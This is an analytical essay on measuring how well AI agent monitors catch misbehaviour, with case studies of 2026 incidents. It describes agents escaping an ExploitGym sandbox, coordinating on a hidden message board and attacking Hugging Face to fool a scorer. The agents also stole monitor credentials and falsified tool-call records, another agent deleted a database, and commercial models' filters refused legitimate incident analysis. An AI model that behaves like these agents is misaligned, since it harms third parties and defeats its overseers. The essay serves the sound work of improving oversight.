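This makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80. If the monitor then flagged Astra 40 times, Astra might have misbehaved 50 times with recall still at 80%, or 100 times with recall down to 40%. The number of flags can't show which happened, though OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra does respect its limits better.

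A guardian that judges only actions, such as Claude Code's judge, would work the same way if the agent's reasoning disappeared. However, it can miss an agent whose actions look innocent but whose reasoning reveals a harmful plan. Anthropic regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary, so a company would lose some protection if either stopped working.

### Reports from outside the laboratories

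Few users seem to have published numbers. Among the customers that Anthropic lists, the payroll company Gusto comes closest. Auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But with a false alarm rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a session with 26 harmless tool calls would have a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. The figure is therefore compatible with auto mode stopping a lot of harm at Gusto or none.

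*RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post, describes a system that combines a risk score with automatic review of code changes. The system reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. These caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. However, RADAR presumably accepted mostly low-risk changes and left the difficult ones to people, which would bias the comparison in its favour. A fair test would randomly assign changes with similar risk scores to RADAR or to a person.

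The most candid report, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), describes a small observer system for agents that write digests and analyses. It looks for errors that a model has turned into believable text, such as an analysis of a "platform crisis" that the model invented after reading an error page. Five fixed checks look for patterns from past incidents. If one finds a match, a model judge reads the text and must support its verdict with exact quotations.

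In tests on saved examples, the fixed checks caught all six known patterns, missed all four new ones, and raised no false alarms on four harmless examples. Wu then ran the observer for 26 days without letting it affect anything, and for 12 days with its alerts switched on, during which it raised none. Wu reports its precision as undefined, because there were no alerts to divide by, and doesn't claim that the lack of alerts proves success. Since the fixed checks had missed all four new patterns in testing, a new problem might never have reached the judge.

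Wu also had records of 24 earlier incidents. In 16, the failure left nothing for the observer to read, for example because a program had died without producing output. Users had originally discovered about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's earlier study. The observer itself failed silently ten times during development, and in one case Wu had connected it to the live system in a way that had no effect.

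### Looking for the misses

The published results leave different gaps.

| | Auto mode | Codex Auto-review | OpenAI's internal monitoring | Wu's observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harmful cases | Actions that people refused or flagged | Mostly synthetic | Recreated incidents | Past incidents that Wu labelled with help from Claude |
| Recall | 83% of 52 | 90.3% and 99.3% | No figure | 6 of 6 known patterns, 0 of 4 new ones |
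| False alarm rate | 0.4% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | No figure | 0 of 4 harmless examples |
| Delay | No figure | No figure | Target of 30 minutes for an alert | Up to 24 hours |
| After a flag | Agent tries a safer method or asks | Agent tries a safer method or asks | People investigate and may pause the work | A person decides |

OpenAI's posts of July, August and September also don't give the number of alerts its internal monitoring raised in real work, or compare those alerts with the problems employees reported. That comparison would be valuable because it could reveal problems the monitor missed.

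A company can also review a random sample of the actions its guardian allowed, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends, but a small sample gives only a rough idea of recall. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, the guardian flags 500, and reviewers find that 50 of those are harmful. The reviewers then read a random 1,000 of the 99,500 unflagged actions and find nothing wrong. The guardian could plausibly have missed up to about 300 harmful actions, so its recall could be anywhere from 14% to 100%.

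The company can learn more by sampling the dangerous actions more heavily. If 5,000 of the unflagged actions moved money or changed live systems, reviewers could read 1,000 of them. Each action they read would stand for five, so two harmful ones would suggest about ten among the 5,000. If the other 94,500 unflagged actions contained no harm, the guardian's recall would be about 83%. The company would still have to sample some of those 94,500, because it could be wrong about which actions are dangerous.

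## What incidents in 2026 show about detection

Tests measure whether a guardian recognises harm, but unlike real incidents, they rarely include the people who have to act on its alarms. For each incident, it is useful to ask whether the operator knew about the agent and what it could access, whether anything was monitoring it, whether the monitor raised an alarm, who noticed the problem first, and how long that took. The fullest answers are available for the July attack on Hugging Face, because both Hugging Face and the company whose agents attacked it have published accounts.

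### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents got out of the sandbox, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

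OpenAI invited staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

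OpenAI knew about these agents because it had launched them, but any record of what they could reach would have been wrong, because a shared service that supplied software packages gave them an indirect route to the internet. Many runs also used the same login for that service, which would have made it harder to tell the agents' actions apart. The agents also created accounts, and responders later removed 22 administrator accounts. A catalogue filled in when an agent is launched wouldn't list accounts the agent creates later.

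OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy of the research model. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still in use and shut it down.

### Warnings before the attack

The message board began on 12 May, when an agent left a note in the shared service asking other agents for a file it lacked. Around 26 May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. That was about six and a half weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

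On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to stop. The alarm prevented nothing, but it would still count as a catch in a recall figure because the tool flagged the right agents and people found the right cause.

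The next alarm came on 5 July, after the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and made it unavailable. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline that day and spent the next day fixing the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July without having dealt with the agents' behaviour, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents were back on the internet.

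IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) blames gaps in both monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes a similar criticism. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. I think the criticism is fair, though the 27 June decision is hard to judge because OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of other alarms the on-call staff received that month. If most of those alarms were false, the staff may have responded as Axelsson expected people to respond to an unreliable detector.

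### Why OpenAI's monitoring didn't stop the agents

The main problem was limited coverage. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it used them mainly on internal coding work rather than research runs. The agents in the test also ran without Auto-review, the guardian that checks Codex's riskier actions. As a result, agents that were told to break into software, and had their safeguards switched off, were supervised less than agents writing ordinary code.

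A risk score might have corrected this, depending on what it measured. A score based on the agents' recorded access could have been low, since they were recorded as having no internet access. TrustX ARC would probably have put them in its top risk tier, as it does with any agent that works without real-time oversight.

OpenAI reports no alarm about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The next alarm in its chronology came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Agents had held administrator credentials for the shared service since 13 July, about six days before that alarm. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five hours after the alarm. In the meantime the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that they tampered with the sensors, but a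 monitor gives little protection if the agents it watches can obtain its credentials.

OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt every run of a given kind, which suggests that its responders had no quick way to do this in July.

OpenAI learned partly by luck that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible, nine days after the break-in began. Without the later intrusion, OpenAI might have taken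 much longer to make the connection. Hugging Face might have made it instead, since its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

### How Hugging Face noticed

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found the break-in through a combination of security signals sorted by a language model.

The company's later timeline is less flattering. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises it as showing that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them at the time. The AI triage probably worked, but late. Neither account gives the time of the first signal, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from the software and how much from people.

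The agents' total time can still be estimated at about 58 hours. By OpenAI's chronology, they first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline that puts the last recovered action at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one server to administrator control across several groups of servers. By the start of 13 July, they had carried out about 94% of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered.

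The busiest day, 11 July, was a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend probably contributed to the delay.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own servers. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the cyber filters. A guardian built on a commercial model could also refuse to read the traces that matter most, so companies should test for this before an incident.

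### Would OpenAI's newer monitors have caught it?

OpenAI claims its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also tested Auto-review on records from the incident and found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

Both claims are plausible, because the agents made little effort to hide their thinking. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. However, OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for either monitor on ordinary research runs. Nobody outside the company has checked the claim about the chain-of-thought monitor, because METR's investigation did not cover how well safeguards work. OpenAI had also tuned its searches of old records to find this kind of behaviour. If that work helped improve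 the current monitor, OpenAI was partly testing the monitor on the same incident it had used to improve it.

An alert also has to lead to a decision. The right people received an accurate alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but the run continued. To prevent this failure, OpenAI has set a 30-minute deadline for ruling out a false alarm or pausing the work, and this deadline may matter more than the new monitor.

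The incident also raises doubts about the traces that guardians read. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records to deceive the automatic scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made the record of a tool call differ from what happened. These were small, obvious tests, but more careful tampering would have been harder to find. By contrast, OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report explains the difference. Either way, a company should collect traces with software that the agent can't alter.

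The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it an innocent description. The first reviewer didn't make clear that the change was malicious. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

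This is a single anecdote, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. The anecdote still supports the design of Claude Code's judge, which never receives the agent's explanations, though such a judge would not have had the clearest evidence in this case.

### Agents with impossible tasks

OpenAI's analysis also suggests that an agent's inability to do its task is a danger sign, which none of the risk scores described earlier includes. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were able to work.

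Companies give agents impossible tasks by accident too. The invoice agent might have to match an invoice to a purchase order that nobody created, and after enough failed searches it might start opening folders it has no reason to open. A company can't always tell in advance which tasks are impossible, but a guardian could count failed attempts and watch an agent more closely once it gets stuck.

### Four other incidents

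The attack on Hugging Face came to light in days. On 18 June an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, but this became known only in August, six to eleven weeks later. Even a guardian that checks logs once a day would be a large improvement.

Anthropic's case may have taken even longer to detect. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, with breaches going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. At least three months passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure, though Anthropic may have known about the breach for weeks before disclosing it. Meta has also reported that a model hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

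On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This firmer response was an improvement on June, when OpenAI let a run continue after an alarm. Whether OpenAI caught the problem early depends on how long the agent had been getting past the filter before anyone noticed.

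An AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, which is a different kind of problem because a deletion may be over in seconds. To protect itself, a company needs a control that holds the command before it runs, or backups that the agent can't reach.

### An alarm within seconds

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported a much faster detection in March. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026) summarises the case. An outside AI agent submitted malicious changes to Datadog's open-source code. Datadog uses a monitor built on language models to pick out security-relevant events in its repositories and classify each change with written reasons. The monitor raised its first alert "a few seconds" after the agent opened a proposed change.

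The monitor had two advantages over OpenAI's in July. All the changes passed through one place, so coverage was nearly complete, and the harmful change was only a proposal that people could still reject. But a proposed change can trigger automatic steps before anyone accepts it, and some of those steps may already have run even when an alert comes within seconds.

The volume was also manageable. The system handles about 10,000 proposed changes a week, so even a 1% false alarm rate would produce only about 100 false alarms. But the agent in this case belonged to a stranger. A company may find it harder to recognise harm from its own agents, which have real permissions and legitimate jobs.

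### The detection delays compared

The table lists the attack on Hugging Face twice, once for each company. The later intrusion into OpenAI's systems has its own row because a different alarm revealed it.

| Incident | Did the operator know the agents? | What was watching | Alarm | Who or what noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access at OpenAI, May | Yes | Little monitoring of agents' reasoning in research runs | Not disclosed | An internal team | About two weeks after the first message |
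| Takeover of OpenAI's shared service, 26 June | Yes | Security monitoring tool | 27 June and 5 July | The tool | About a day to the first alarm, nine days to shutdown |
| Attack on Hugging Face, seen from OpenAI | Yes | Security monitoring tool | None reported during the attack | Hugging Face | Nine days to trace it to OpenAI's agents |
| Attack on Hugging Face, seen from Hugging Face | No, they were outsiders | Several security tools, with AI triage | Yes, at first without enough priority | The AI triage | About 58 hours to the last recovered action |
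| Later intrusion into OpenAI's systems | Yes | Security monitoring tool | 19 July | The tool | About six days to the alarm, then more than five hours to begin stopping the runs |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | – | – | – | – | Six to eleven weeks |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Yes | – | – | – | At least three months to disclosure |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Yes | Network filter | – | – | – |
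| Datadog, reported in March | No, it was an outsider | Model-based reviewer of code changes | Yes | The reviewer | A few seconds to the alarm |

The delays measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. In the two best-documented cases at OpenAI, the takeover of the shared service and the intrusion of 19 July, a tool raised an alarm, and more damage followed while people decided what to do. Better recall alone would not have prevented that later damage.

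### Why incidents can't give a recall figure

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which large AI companies' agents did things their users didn't want, escaped from tests or fabricated results. These cases show that the problem recurs, but not how often monitors fail, because companies seldom publish their successful catches. Suppose monitors stop 90 of 100 dangerous attempts, and the public hears about all ten failures but only one success. Recall is 90%, but calculating it from the published cases would give 9%. Incidents that nobody has noticed would bias the estimate upward.

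The companies involved also largely investigate themselves. OpenAI (2026) conducted its review with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, under the oversight of its own Safety and Security Committee. Wijk and colleagues were much more independent and took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed the questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The published accounts of the Hugging Face attack are more trustworthy than most, because the victim published its own reconstruction and it broadly agrees with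 OpenAI's account. The victim based this reconstruction on logs recovered from a server the agents had used, and compared it with its platform's records.

Several of the incidents arose in tests or training, where agents had unusual tasks and fewer safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack systems during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions of its commercial products. A company that uses an agent to match invoices should therefore expect far fewer attempted break-ins than OpenAI had in July. It has less reason to expect that it would handle alarms better, because its alarms can also arrive at weekends, its staff can also share logins, and people who notice something odd can also fail to report it to the security team.
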